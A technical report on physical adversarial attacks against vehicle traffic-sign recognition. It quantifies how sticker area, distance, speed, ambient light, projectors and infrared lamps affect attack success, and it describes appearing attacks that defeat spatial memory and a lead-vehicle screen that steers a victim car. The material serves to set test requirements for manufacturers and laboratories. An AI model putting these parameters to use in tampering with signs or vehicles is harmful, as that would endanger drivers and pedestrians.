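The REAP benchmark shows the effect of size on a much larger sample. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 signs from street photographs and used a program to add patches that matched each sign's perspective and brightness. The attacker knew the detector and had to use one pattern for all signs of the same type. A trial was one sign in one photograph, and the attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or misclassified it.

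In the version with 100 sign types, three ordinary detectors missed or misread between 4 and 19 per cent of the clean signs. A 10-inch square on each sign raised the share to between 15 and 34 per cent, a strip of 10 by 20 inches to between 22 and 43 per cent, and two such strips to between 50 and 73 per cent. Failures increased steadily with sticker area, and there was no threshold below which stickers were safe.

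The researchers also grouped the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The following table gives the success rate of the 10-inch square on eight of these classes with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DINO. The area ratios are based on the benchmark's assumed sign dimensions.

| Sign | Patch area ratio | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
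| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| Triangle, point down | 10% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 92.3% |
| Triangle, point up | 18% | 65.7% | 11.1% |
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 49.5% |

Attack success tends to rise with the area ratio, but it varies widely between signs with almost the same ratio. At ratios of 9 to 10 per cent, the success rate on Faster R-CNN ranges from 3.8 to 34 per cent, and the rate for the octagon falls from 27.7 to 2 per cent with a different detector. Part of the variation comes from how the classes are defined. A small rectangle detected as a medium one counts as a successful attack, but a 30 km/h sign read as 80 km/h does not, because both are circles.

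Hingun and colleagues identify lighting and the patch's position as two of the strongest influences on attack success. Their benchmark does not break the results down by zone of the sign, so a laboratory would have to make its own measurements to set limits for the border or the symbol.

Tests on clean drawings of signs can make a vehicle look much weaker than it is. The 10-inch square succeeded against Faster R-CNN 73 per cent of the time when pasted onto drawings, compared with 39 per cent on photographs of real signs. Training on attacked images reduced failures considerably. Across the 100 sign types, Faster R-CNN then failed on 3.8 per cent of signs with the small square and 13.9 per cent with the two strips. The same training protected the detector YOLOF much less against the strips, which still made it fail on 57.7 per cent of signs.

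### Patches measured as a share of the image

Many papers state the size of a patch as a share of the whole image, which is easily confused with an area ratio but is a different quantity. PhysPatch, the method by Guo and colleagues that combines a patch with a pixel budget, is an appearing attack. The attacker puts a patch on some other surface in the street and tries to make a multimodal model, which takes both pictures and text, report a stop sign that is not there. The standard patch measures 120 × 120 pixels in a 1,600 × 900 image, exactly 1 per cent of the image.

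A test of patch size used 100 images, with one trial per image. Enlarging the patch from 90 × 90 to 150 × 150 pixels nearly tripled its area. The success rate rose from 38 to 47 per cent on Llama 3.2, from 33 to 42 per cent on GPT-4o and from 21 to 30 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 13 to 14 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4. These gains are small for so much extra area, perhaps because the pixel budget kept the patch faint at every size. Newer models have since replaced all four of those tested.

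The researchers also printed patches for ten street scenes and photographed them. The attack succeeded in one to three scenes, depending on the model, compared with two to five when they inserted the patches digitally. Ten scenes are too few for a reliable success rate, but a drop from digital to printed patches is expected.

The physical size of these patches depends on the camera and the distance. With the example camera, an object 120 pixels wide measures 60 cm at 10 m and 3 m at 50 m. A person could carry the smaller one under an arm, but the larger one would need a billboard. A limit of "one per cent of the image" therefore constrains an attacker only if the requirement also states the camera and the distance.

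Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no patch up to a stated size can change the result for a given image. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a common assumption that the attacker knows the whole defence and may place one square block, with any content, anywhere in the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a certified defence, masks parts of the image in two rounds and compares the model's predictions. If a mask covers the entire patch, the model receives only genuine image content. Larger patches need larger masks, which also hide more of the object.

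Test images are usually 224 × 224 pixels. *PatchGuard* (2020) assumed patches covering 1 to 3 per cent of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) used patches of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2 per cent, on German traffic signs, and *MRCert* (2026) still uses patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. Some evaluations use much larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) increases the width in steps from 16 to 112 pixels, at which point the patch covers a quarter of the image.

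If a 0.76 m stop sign spans the full width of such an image, 32 pixels correspond to a sticker 11 cm square, or about 2.5 per cent of the sign. The 22 cm square from the 10 per cent limit is about 64 pixels wide. At that size, *PatchCleanser* could guarantee the correct answer for 46.1 per cent of images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. A classifier for a few dozen sign types might do better, but the common 2 per cent assumption falls short of a 10 per cent requirement. If the sign spans only half the width, 32 pixels correspond to 22 cm, so a manufacturer that relies on a certificate has to state how tightly its software crops the sign.

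A guarantee against one square patch also does not extend to four smaller squares in different places, even if their total area is the same. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* includes a test with several patches, but together they cover only 1 per cent of the image.

The patches assumed for detectors, which process the whole street scene, are far too large for signs. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) allows a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, placed anywhere, and notes that such a patch can cover small objects completely, which makes a defence impossible. In a picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 1 per cent is about 20,700 pixels. The 0.75 m sign from the earlier examples fills at most 900 pixels at 50 m, so the patch has at least 23 times the sign's area.

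### Where the vehicle's responsibility ends

A requirement needs a limit beyond which failing to read the sign is no longer the vehicle's fault. That limit has to be based on what people can still read, because the experiments do not supply one. Failures in REAP began well below any coverage that would make a sign unreadable, and the strip of tape worked at 0.3 per cent coverage.

The percentage of a sign covered by stickers is a poor measure of its legibility, although a fixed percentage is the simplest limit to set and any laboratory can check it. On a round speed-limit sign 0.75 m across, a digit 14 cm wide and 30 cm high takes up 420 cm², slightly less than a tenth of the face. A 10 per cent limit would therefore let an attacker cover the whole digit, and neither a driver nor a camera could then read the speed limit. Much more of a stop sign can be covered because its shape alone identifies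 it. When Hingun and colleagues covered signs completely, one specially trained detector still assigned about a third of them to the right shape class.

Mobileye's position was much more favourable to the manufacturer. CBS News reported that Mobileye responded to the McAfee test by saying the altered sign could also make human drivers read 85 instead of 35. Jalopnik countered that no sober, sighted person would be fooled. After a separate demonstration that used a projector, Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica (*Signs from above*) that they count something as spoofing only if a person would not be expected to recognise it as an attack. The reporter objected that the camera had accepted a sign no human driver would accept.

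Together, Mobileye's two arguments would excuse the vehicle's errors both when people misread the sign and when they notice the tampering. That would leave only changes that people overlook, which are close to the invisible perturbations that a physical attacker has little reason to use. Mobileye made a better argument in its fuller statement, printed in Claims Journal (2020), that the tested system assists a human driver and that autonomous vehicles will also use other data, such as maps. This is a good reason to set different limits for driver assistance and driverless cars, but it does not show that the sign was illegible.

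The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) bar the authorities from enforcing a rule that depends on a sign if the sign was not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person". The Kansas Legislature's *2023 Kansas Statutes* (2023) contain the same test. These laws determine when a driver has committed an offence, not what a camera must be able to read, but they set the limit where most people would expect it. A self-driving vehicle should be able to read any sign that a driver would have to obey.

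A laboratory can turn this standard into a measurement by showing the altered signs to a panel of drivers. Shua and colleagues ran a comparable study to check that people understood their redesigned signs. They analysed answers from 108 participants, who chose between seven meanings. Those who saw the standard signs, without stickers, were right 94 per cent of the time. A panel will therefore make some mistakes even on clean signs, so the limit should be relative to its score on those signs. The participants also answered at a computer with no traffic to watch, so for a vehicle requirement, the panel should see each sign briefly and at the size it appears from the driver's seat.

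With invented values, the clause could read: "The vehicle shall read every sign whose stickers cover at most 10 per cent of the face and 480 cm², provided that the share of drivers who read the sign correctly within two seconds is no more than five percentage points lower than for the clean sign." The laboratory uses the area limits to decide which stickers to make, and the panel of drivers rules out those that stop too many people from reading the sign correctly. McAfee's tape would have suited such a panel, since Mobileye and its critics disagreed about how well drivers could read the altered sign.

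When stickers exceed the legibility limit, a driver cannot read the sign but knows that information is missing and can slow down. A TSR system can reasonably report nothing when a digit is hidden, but reporting 80 km/h is still an error. The requirement can therefore be a correct reading up to the limit and, beyond it, no reading that permits a higher speed than the genuine sign.

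## Viewing distance, angle and vehicle motion

A sticker of fixed size fills more pixels as the car approaches. A limit on sticker area therefore describes an attack only if it is given with the distances, angles and speeds at which the camera records the sticker.

### A sign turned away from the camera

The formula for pixels on target assumed a sign that squarely faces the camera. If the sign turns about its post by an angle θ, its visible width shrinks to its real width multiplied by the cosine of θ. For a sign near the centre of the picture, this gives

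width in pixels = focal length in pixels × sign width × cos θ ÷ distance.

At 50 m, the 0.75 m sign from the earlier examples is 30 pixels wide when it faces the camera, 29 at 15 degrees, 26 at 30 degrees and 15 at 60 degrees. Its height stays at 30 pixels, so a 60-degree turn halves only the columns available to a pattern. Doubling the distance halves both the columns and the rows, so a laboratory can't use a distance test in place of an angle test.

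On a real road, a sign usually stands beside the lane and faces along it. If it stands 4.8 m to the side of the camera, the angle between the line of sight and the road is about 5 degrees at 60 m and 26 degrees at 10 m. In a distortion-free camera that points straight ahead, the sign moves towards the edge of the picture but does not become narrower relative to its height, because its face stays parallel to the image sensor. Turning the sign by 26 degrees would make it look narrower, so a requirement for a test at 26 degrees has to specify whether the sign is set to the side or turned. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) objected to earlier experiments that moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate different angles. They placed their own signs at the roadside and filmed along the driving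 direction.

### Time in view and number of frames

The sign leaves the picture when its distance from the image centre reaches half the image width. For the example camera, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 4.8 m to the side does so at 2,000 × 4.8 ÷ 960 = 10 m. If the detector first finds the sign at 60 m, the car covers 50 m with the sign in view. Then

time in view = (first distance − last distance) ÷ speed,

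number of frames = time in view × frame rate.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a vehicle covers the 50 metres over which the sign is in view in 3.6 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108 frames in that time. The same stretch at other speeds gives the following values.

| Speed | Time in view | Frames | Distance between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h (5 mph) | 22 s | about 670 | 7 cm |
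| 20 km/h | 9 s | 270 | 19 cm |
| 50 km/h | 3.6 s | 108 | 46 cm |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 54 | 93 cm |

Most of these frames show a small sign. Between 60 m and 30 m, the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels, and at 50 km/h this takes 65 frames. Between 20 m and 10 m, it grows from 75 to 150 pixels in only 22 frames. Wang and colleagues derived the general rule from the pinhole formula. At constant speed, the number of frames for each additional pixel of sign width is

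frame rate × focal length in pixels × sign width ÷ (speed × width in pixels²).

A sign appears at twice the pixel width in a quarter as many frames. Earlier attack methods sampled all sign sizes equally often during training, which gave large, close views far more weight than they have on the road.

### Where a wrong reading still matters

A car that detects a stop sign too late can't stop at the line, whatever it reads afterwards. The distance it needs is

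stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

Suppose the system takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 m before braking and 16.1 m while braking, for a total of 23 m. With gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs 35 m. If the stop line is level with the sign, a car that brakes hard can stop in time if the system detects the sign between 60 m and 23 m away, a stretch that contains 80 of the 108 frames. With gentler braking, only 53 frames are early enough. Detecting the sign in a later frame may still reduce the speed at which the car crosses the line.

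A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so a correct reading at 10 m is still early enough for the dashboard display. A requirement that sets the same distance range for stop signs and speed limit signs will either test stop signs at distances too short for the result to matter or leave out useful readings of speed limit signs.

Wang and colleagues called the distances that matter the "system-critical range". This range begins where the detector can first find the clean sign and ends at the minimum braking distance, which they put at about 15 m for 30 mph and 20 m for 35 mph. They filmed stop signs with printed attacks between 45 m and 4 m and measured how often each detector found the sign in successive distance intervals, most of them 5 m long. They applied these detection rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. In ten runs each at 25, 30 and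 35 mph, none of the older attacks made the car cross the stop line.

The most successful of those attacks, RP2 against the detector YOLOv2, had nevertheless hidden the sign in 71 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine stretches. Much of that figure is due to the detector itself, which did not find the clean sign beyond 20 m either. Five stretches therefore counted as near-perfect attacks although the stickers had contributed nothing. Between 10 m and 20 m, YOLOv2 found the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without them. A laboratory has to film the clean sign over the same distances, and should not credit the attack with frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway.

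Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the system-critical range, which raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by around 70 percentage points on average. Their attack on YOLOv5 never worked at 25 mph, but worked in 80 per cent of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph. The faster car had to decide further from the sign, where the attack hid it in almost every frame. At 25 mph, the car could still detect the sign between 15 m and 10 m away, where the attack hid it only about 4 per cent of the time. A version tuned for short distances worked in 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph. Testers who use the lowest speed for safety can therefore miss an attack that works at normal speed.

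A more recent outdoor test had the opposite result, with a patch that worked only at close range. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector between 20 m and 12 m, because the camera could not capture enough of the pattern. It hid the sign in 78 per cent of frames between 12 m and 8 m, and in all frames between 8 m and 4 m. Between 4 m and 1 m, this fell to 46 per cent, because the patch design had rarely included such close views.

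A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 10 m to stop, given the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed above. It would have detected this sign before the patch began to work, and would stop in time if it acted on those detections and kept the sign in memory. Test reports should give the success rate for each distance band, because an average over the whole approach would not show this.

AdROD is a defence that generates varied versions of the detector while the car is driving, so that a patch designed for one version is less likely to fool the others. One mode runs ten versions on every frame. The other saves computing time by running them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, which is unusual because an approaching sign normally grows until it leaves the picture. In the outdoor test, the two modes reduced the average attack success rate per frame to 2.5 and 5.8 per cent respectively.

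Wu and colleagues also took part in a third-party test with a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and a camera recording 10 frames per second. The wide field of view made the sign appear smaller, so they prepared one patch for low-resolution images and one for high-resolution images. The patches hid the sign from the undefended detector in 71.9 and 75.9 per cent of frames, and from the defended ones in 22 to 35 per cent. These percentages exactly match counts out of 32 and 29 frames, which would be about three seconds of driving per patch. If so, the results come from two short recordings and give little evidence of how much they would vary from pass to pass.

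In simulations at 20 to 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more stop signs as its speed rose. The continuous defence prevented all missed stops. With the on-demand mode, the car occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h, where it had few frames to start tracking the sign. It missed stops more often when the detector ran 5 to 10 times per second instead of 20. A requirement therefore needs to specify the rate at which the vehicle processes images, which may be lower than the camera's frame rate.

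### Small prints and slow cars

Many laboratories print signs at reduced size because a full-size sign needs more space and a larger printer. A small sign produces the same image width as a large one if the ratio of width to distance is the same, so

full-size distance = test distance × full-size width ÷ printed width.

*The Outline of Deception*, the December 2025 study of edge patches, used signs printed on A4 paper, which is 21 cm wide. The researchers photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, equivalent to 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 m for a sign 0.75 m wide. All three equivalent distances are shorter than the 10 m at which the sign leaves the example camera's picture.

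The researchers cropped the photographs and scaled test images to 128 × 128 pixels for the classifiers. A full-size sign must be about 12 m from the example camera to appear 128 pixels wide. The edge patch's width was 4 per cent of the image's shorter side, or 3 cm on a 0.75 m sign that fills the image. At 50 m, a strip this wide would span just over one pixel, so hardly any of its pattern would remain.

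In these photographs, the attack fooled the classifier it was designed on 78.3 per cent of the time and three other classifiers 43 to 52 per cent of the time. The success rate fell as the distance increased from 0.5 to 1.5 m, which the researchers attributed partly to the small size of the prints. It changed little between 0 and 15 degrees, but a turn of 15 degrees makes a sign look only 3 per cent narrower. The experiment shows that the pattern can still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, but not that it works at driving distances.

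A scaled test also has to reduce the speed. If the sign is 3.6 times smaller, a model car has to travel at about 14 km/h for the sign to grow in the picture as fast as a full-size sign does at 50 km/h.

Slow tests with full-size objects have a different weakness, because they can omit the longer distances that matter at higher speeds. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian with an A4 sheet on the chest. The detector found the pedestrian reliably when the sheet was blank but failed completely when it carried the patch. The researchers tested only close range, arguing that attacks at longer distances are unlikely to create much danger. That is reasonable at 7 km/h, where a car with the assumed reaction time and brakes stops within about 1.3 m. At 50 km/h, the car has to detect the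 pedestrian at least 23 m away, so whether it can stop depends on how the patch affects detection at longer distances.

### Four commercial cars

All the results above come from research models or simulated vehicles. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports tests on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The researchers borrowed or rented the cars. To keep the car models secret, they named five possibilities, one of which they had not tested.

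Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks and designed each on two public models, making six altered versions of each sign. This gave 30 combinations, all of them transfer attacks.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in ambient light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and the car drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The researchers repeated every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

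Of the 30 combinations, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to other models. The drop reflects a stricter measure as well as different software, because those papers mostly counted frames, while the new test counted displays. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and all the attacks on that car's speed limit function failed.

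The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too generous to be a lower bound, because it includes all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells. Three runs are also few, since an attack that worked on half of all passes would still fail all three about one time in eight.

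To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car and displayed a clean sign in front of it for one or three seconds. They hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, so the researchers concluded that these cars used spatial memorization.

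Spatial memorization makes a stop sign harder to hide, but it can't fully explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Differences between the detectors must also have mattered, but the researchers could not examine them because the commercial software is closed.

### How memory changes the success rate

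Against spatial memorization, a hiding attack must succeed at every opportunity the car has to store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are N independent opportunities and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then for a whole pass

hiding success = p^N

appearing success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The second formula subtracts from 1 the chance that every attempt fails. With 20 opportunities, a hiding attack with p = 0.95 succeeds on only 36 per cent of passes, while an appearing attack with p = 0.05 succeeds on 64 per cent.

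*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calculates the number of opportunities, N, by dividing the time a sign is in view by the time the car takes to store it. The parked-car experiment showed that one second is enough, but the researchers did not test shorter displays. For the 3.6-second approach at 50 km/h, N could therefore be anywhere from 3.6, if storage takes one second, to 108, if one frame is enough.

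| Independent opportunities | Hiding, p = 0.95 | Appearing, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3.6 | 83% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 108 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Speed has a similar effect. At 5 mph (about 8 km/h), the car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 m. With a storage time of one second, the hiding attack's success rate is then 32 per cent, compared with 83 per cent at 50 km/h. The rooftop tests gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign than normal driving would, so the 6.67 per cent figure may understate the danger from hiding attacks on the road.

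In practice p changes with distance, so the researchers multiplied the success rates of successive stretches. An attack that hides the sign in every frame of one half of the approach and in no frame of the other half has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but the car will always store the sign. An appearing attack with the same pattern will always succeed. The researchers applied the formula to the hiding and appearing versions of an attack called SIB. The hiding version was about three times as successful as the appearing version when they counted frames against the model it was designed on. For a whole pass with memory, they calculated success rates of 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for appearing.

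These formulas assume that the outcome at one opportunity does not affect the chances at the next. But consecutive frames at 50 km/h are only 46 cm of road apart, with the same sticker and almost the same light and background, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. This correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely. If all 20 opportunities always had the same outcome, they would count as one, and the success rates would be 95 per cent for hiding and 5 per cent for appearing. If the outcomes agreed in groups of four, there would be five independent opportunities, and the rates would be 77 and 23 per cent.

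The earlier simulations by Wang and colleagues also treated frames as independent, because the program removed detections at random. Some trackers drop an object after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in half the frames and the errors are independent, any given six consecutive frames will all be misses only 1.6 per cent of the time. On a real road the misses may come in long runs, so the simulations may have made the older attacks look weaker than they were. A test laboratory can avoid this problem by driving complete passes and counting those in which the vehicle reacts wrongly. Frame counts are still useful for finding the distances at which an attack works.

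A manufacturer can't remove the imbalance by requiring more detections before the car stores a sign. If the car needs two detections in a row, then with 20 independent opportunities the appearing attack's success rate falls from 64 to about 4 per cent, but the hiding attack's rises from 36 to about 96 per cent. A requirement therefore has to set limits for both attacks and apply them to the same software version. Otherwise the manufacturer could pass one test by changing a setting that makes the other result worse.

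Tests of an appearing attack on commercial cars fit the predicted imbalance. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble advertisements or graffiti but are detected as signs. They printed the posters 60 cm square and drove cars from two leading brands past them ten times per scenario. The cars displayed the false sign on 97 per cent of passes.

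Memory was probably not the only reason, because the posters also worked well in individual frames. On a research detector in sunshine, the false stop sign succeeded in 85.4 per cent of frames and the false speed limit in 97.7 per cent. Distance mattered much more for some detectors than for others. In one comparison, the false stop sign fooled YOLOv4 in every frame up to 10 m but in only 17 per cent of frames between 25 m and 30 m, while it fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame at all distances tested. For a car with spatial memorization, YOLOv4's low rate between 25 m and 30 m offers little protection, because the poster can still fool the detector as the car gets closer.

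### Attacks that travel with the car

The time in view has a natural limit only if the attacker's object stands still. If it moves in the same direction as the car, the relevant speed is the difference between the two:

time in view = distance range ÷ (speed of the car − speed of the object).

A car travelling at 50 km/h behind a lorry at 45 km/h takes 36 seconds to narrow the gap from 60 m to 10 m, ten times as long as it would take with a fixed sign. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the gap stays constant and the formula gives no upper limit.

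Pedestrians can use this effect only in slow traffic. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an attack with printed patches on pedestrians' T-shirts, and notes that the wearers can match the vehicle's speed to stay in view longer. Walking at 5 km/h beside a car moving at 50 km/h extends the time in view only from 3.6 to 4.0 seconds, but beside a car moving at 10 km/h it doubles the time from 18 to 36 seconds. The wearers can also switch the attack off by moving apart, since it depends on several people standing close together. Even with more time in view, a wrong detection may not change how the car drives. The detector often reported a stop sign in place of a pedestrian, yet the vehicle did not stop.

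A lead vehicle is a better carrier for a patch. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) considers a patch on the rear of a lead vehicle that disrupts the distance estimate of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap. The study gives an effective range of less than 80 m as an example. It inserted errors of the size reported in earlier work into the network's output and did not test the patch optically.

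In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attack lasts for the whole journey. A system called JackZebra shows patterns on a screen at the back of a vehicle driving about 12 m ahead of the victim, which uses an end-to-end driving model. JackZebra tracks the victim's response with a rear-facing camera and switches between patterns for different steering directions to lead the victim to another destination. At traffic lights and stop signs, the attacker turns the pattern off so that the victim obeys them as usual.

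The victim's simulated camera produced an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 110-degree field of view, giving a focal length of about 670 pixels. At 12 m, each metre of screen therefore spans about 56 pixels. This resolution is modest, but it barely changes during the drive, so the attacker does not have to design for every distance between 60 m and 10 m.

In simulation, the system brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models. The attack failed more often on routes with more junctions. With one model, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and on 10 of 13 with three. On one route tested in 14 combinations of weather and lighting, the victim followed the attacker's path to the end in 11. Two of the three failures occurred in heavy rain. In the third, low sun reflected off the back of the lead vehicle as it turned through a junction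 and changed the colours of the pattern.

The physical test was much more limited. Sun and colleagues used a small model car with a phone screen as the attacker and a second model car as the victim, in two indoor settings. They programmed the victim to drive straight, but the patterns made it steer 20.5 degrees to the left on average in one phase, and 13.1 and 10.0 degrees to the right in others, during runs of 12 to 18 seconds. This confirms that a real camera can pick up the patterns from a moving screen, but not that the attack could take a full-size car across a city.

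A fixed distance range is not enough to bound such an attack, so the requirement has to limit the exposure directly. For example, a laboratory could test a screen of up to one square metre, 8 to 20 m ahead, for at most 60 seconds and with a speed difference of no more than 5 km/h. These values are invented, and the time limit needs the most careful justification because an attacker who shares a road with the victim by chance may lose contact at the next junction, while one who follows a planned route may stay in front for several kilometres. Frames from a nearly constant view are also strongly correlated, so a longer test should vary the gap, lighting and road curvature.

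## Ambient light, projected light and reactive materials

A sticker reflects a share of whatever light falls on it, so it contrasts with the sign about as strongly at noon as at dusk. A projected pattern loses contrast as the ambient light from the sun, the sky and street lamps increases. The same projector can therefore mislead a camera in the evening and have hardly any effect at midday. A requirement that limits the projector's power also needs to state the ambient light level.

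### The ratio of added to ambient light

Manufacturers give a projector's output in lumens, the total visible light it emits. If all of this light falls evenly on one area, then

illuminance in lux = output in lumens ÷ lit area in square metres.

A 3,000-lumen projector that lights 0.5 m², roughly the area of a 0.76 m stop sign's face, adds 6,000 lux. That is 30 times the ambient light at dusk (200 lux) but 0.6 times the ambient light on an overcast day (10,000 lux).

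The camera receives the light that the sign reflects. For a matt surface,

luminance = reflectance × illuminance ÷ π,

where luminance is the surface's brightness as the camera records it and reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects. Dividing the luminance of a lit spot by that of an unlit spot in the same paint removes both the reflectance and π:

brightness ratio = 1 + added illuminance ÷ ambient illuminance.

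The projector makes the lit spot 31 times as bright as its surroundings at dusk, but only 1.6 times as bright on the overcast day.

The ratio of projected to ambient light matters more than absolute brightness because cameras adjust their exposure automatically. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) tested an attack with a visible-light projector. Their camera shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, which kept the sign at a similar brightness in the picture but made the projected pattern fade.

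Reflectance does matter when the attacker wants one colour to look like another. Suppose the red background of a stop sign reflects 5 per cent of green light and the white letters reflect 80 per cent. To make the background as bright as the letters in the camera's green channel, the attacker needs

0.05 × (ambient + added) = 0.8 × ambient,

so the added light must be 15 times the ambient light. At 200 lux this takes 3,000 lux, which the example projector can supply. At 10,000 lux it takes 150,000 lux, or 75,000 lumens on 0.5 m². A projector also cannot darken anything, so it can't print black bars on white paint as a sticker can.

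Much of the projected light misses the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues measured a projector output of about 2,200 lumens, but only about 800 lux on a sign 60 cm wide and 2 m away. These figures imply a lit area of about 2.75 m², several times larger than the sign. At a fixed lens setting, doubling the distance quadruples the lit area and cuts the illuminance to a quarter. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 projector with a long-range lens could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 m, and a $44,379 model could do so from 13 m.

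### A visible projector at dusk

In the indoor tests, Lovisotto and colleagues filmed the sign from 1 to 12 m away, at angles of up to 30 degrees. They designed a separate pattern for each model and light level. The following table gives the share of video frames in which the model did not recognise the stop sign. The second column is the projector's 800 lux divided by the ambient light.

| Ambient light | Added ÷ ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
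|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack succeeds less often on every model as the ratio falls, but no single ratio separates safe conditions from dangerous ones. At 300 lux, the attack almost always fooled two of the models, while Mask R-CNN still recognised most of the signs, sometimes from the octagonal outline alone.

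A road test shortly before sunset, at 120 lux, gave similar results. As a car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, the attack succeeded in all frames against the two classifiers and in over 77 per cent of frames against the two detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues concluded that the attack is practical below about 400 lux, the level they give for sunrise or sunset on a clear day.

Training on attacked images cut the attack's success rate per frame at 120 lux from almost 100 per cent to 20 per cent on GTSRB-CNN and to 0.06 per cent on LISA-CNN. But the tests reused the original projected patterns, and an attacker who redesigned them for the retrained models might do better.

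### Why lux fails for infrared

A short calculation shows how far the eye-based weighting of lux understates infrared light. For light of a single wavelength,

illuminance = 683 × eye sensitivity × irradiance,

where the eye's sensitivity is 1 at its peak, for green light at 555 nanometres (nm). One watt per square metre of green light is therefore 683 lux. At 808 nm, in the near infrared, the sensitivity is only about two millionths. A lamp that puts 12 W of infrared light on 0.5 m² produces an irradiance of 24 W/m², but a lux meter would register about 0.03 lux. A limit of 800 lux on added light would permit an infrared lamp more than 20,000 times as strong.

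The camera has its own weighting. At each wavelength,

camera signal ∝ irradiance × reflectance of the sign × filter transmission × sensor sensitivity,

and the sensor adds up the results over all wavelengths. According to Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, typical camera sensors respond to light between 780 and 1,000 nm, whereas human vision ends at about 760 nm. Colour sensors often have a local peak in sensitivity between 800 and 900 nm, and the light appears red, purple or magenta in the picture. A limit on infrared emitters therefore needs an irradiance and a wavelength, and the test report needs the camera's response at that wavelength.

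An infrared cut-off filter in front of the sensor can greatly change the result. If the filter transmits 1 per cent of light at 808 nm, the sensor receives as much light from a 24 W/m² lamp at that wavelength as an unfiltered sensor would from 0.24 W/m².

Researchers disagree about how common these filters are in vehicles. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) states that modern vehicles such as the Tesla Model 3 often lack them, because they cost money and weaken the camera's vision at night. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites manufacturers and research organisations as saying that most commercial cameras have one, though many of those cameras may never go into cars. Each position also suits its own team's attack, since Zimmer's needs an unfiltered camera and Yuan's does not. A manufacturer can check its own vehicle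 by measuring the transmission of the complete camera, including the windscreen.

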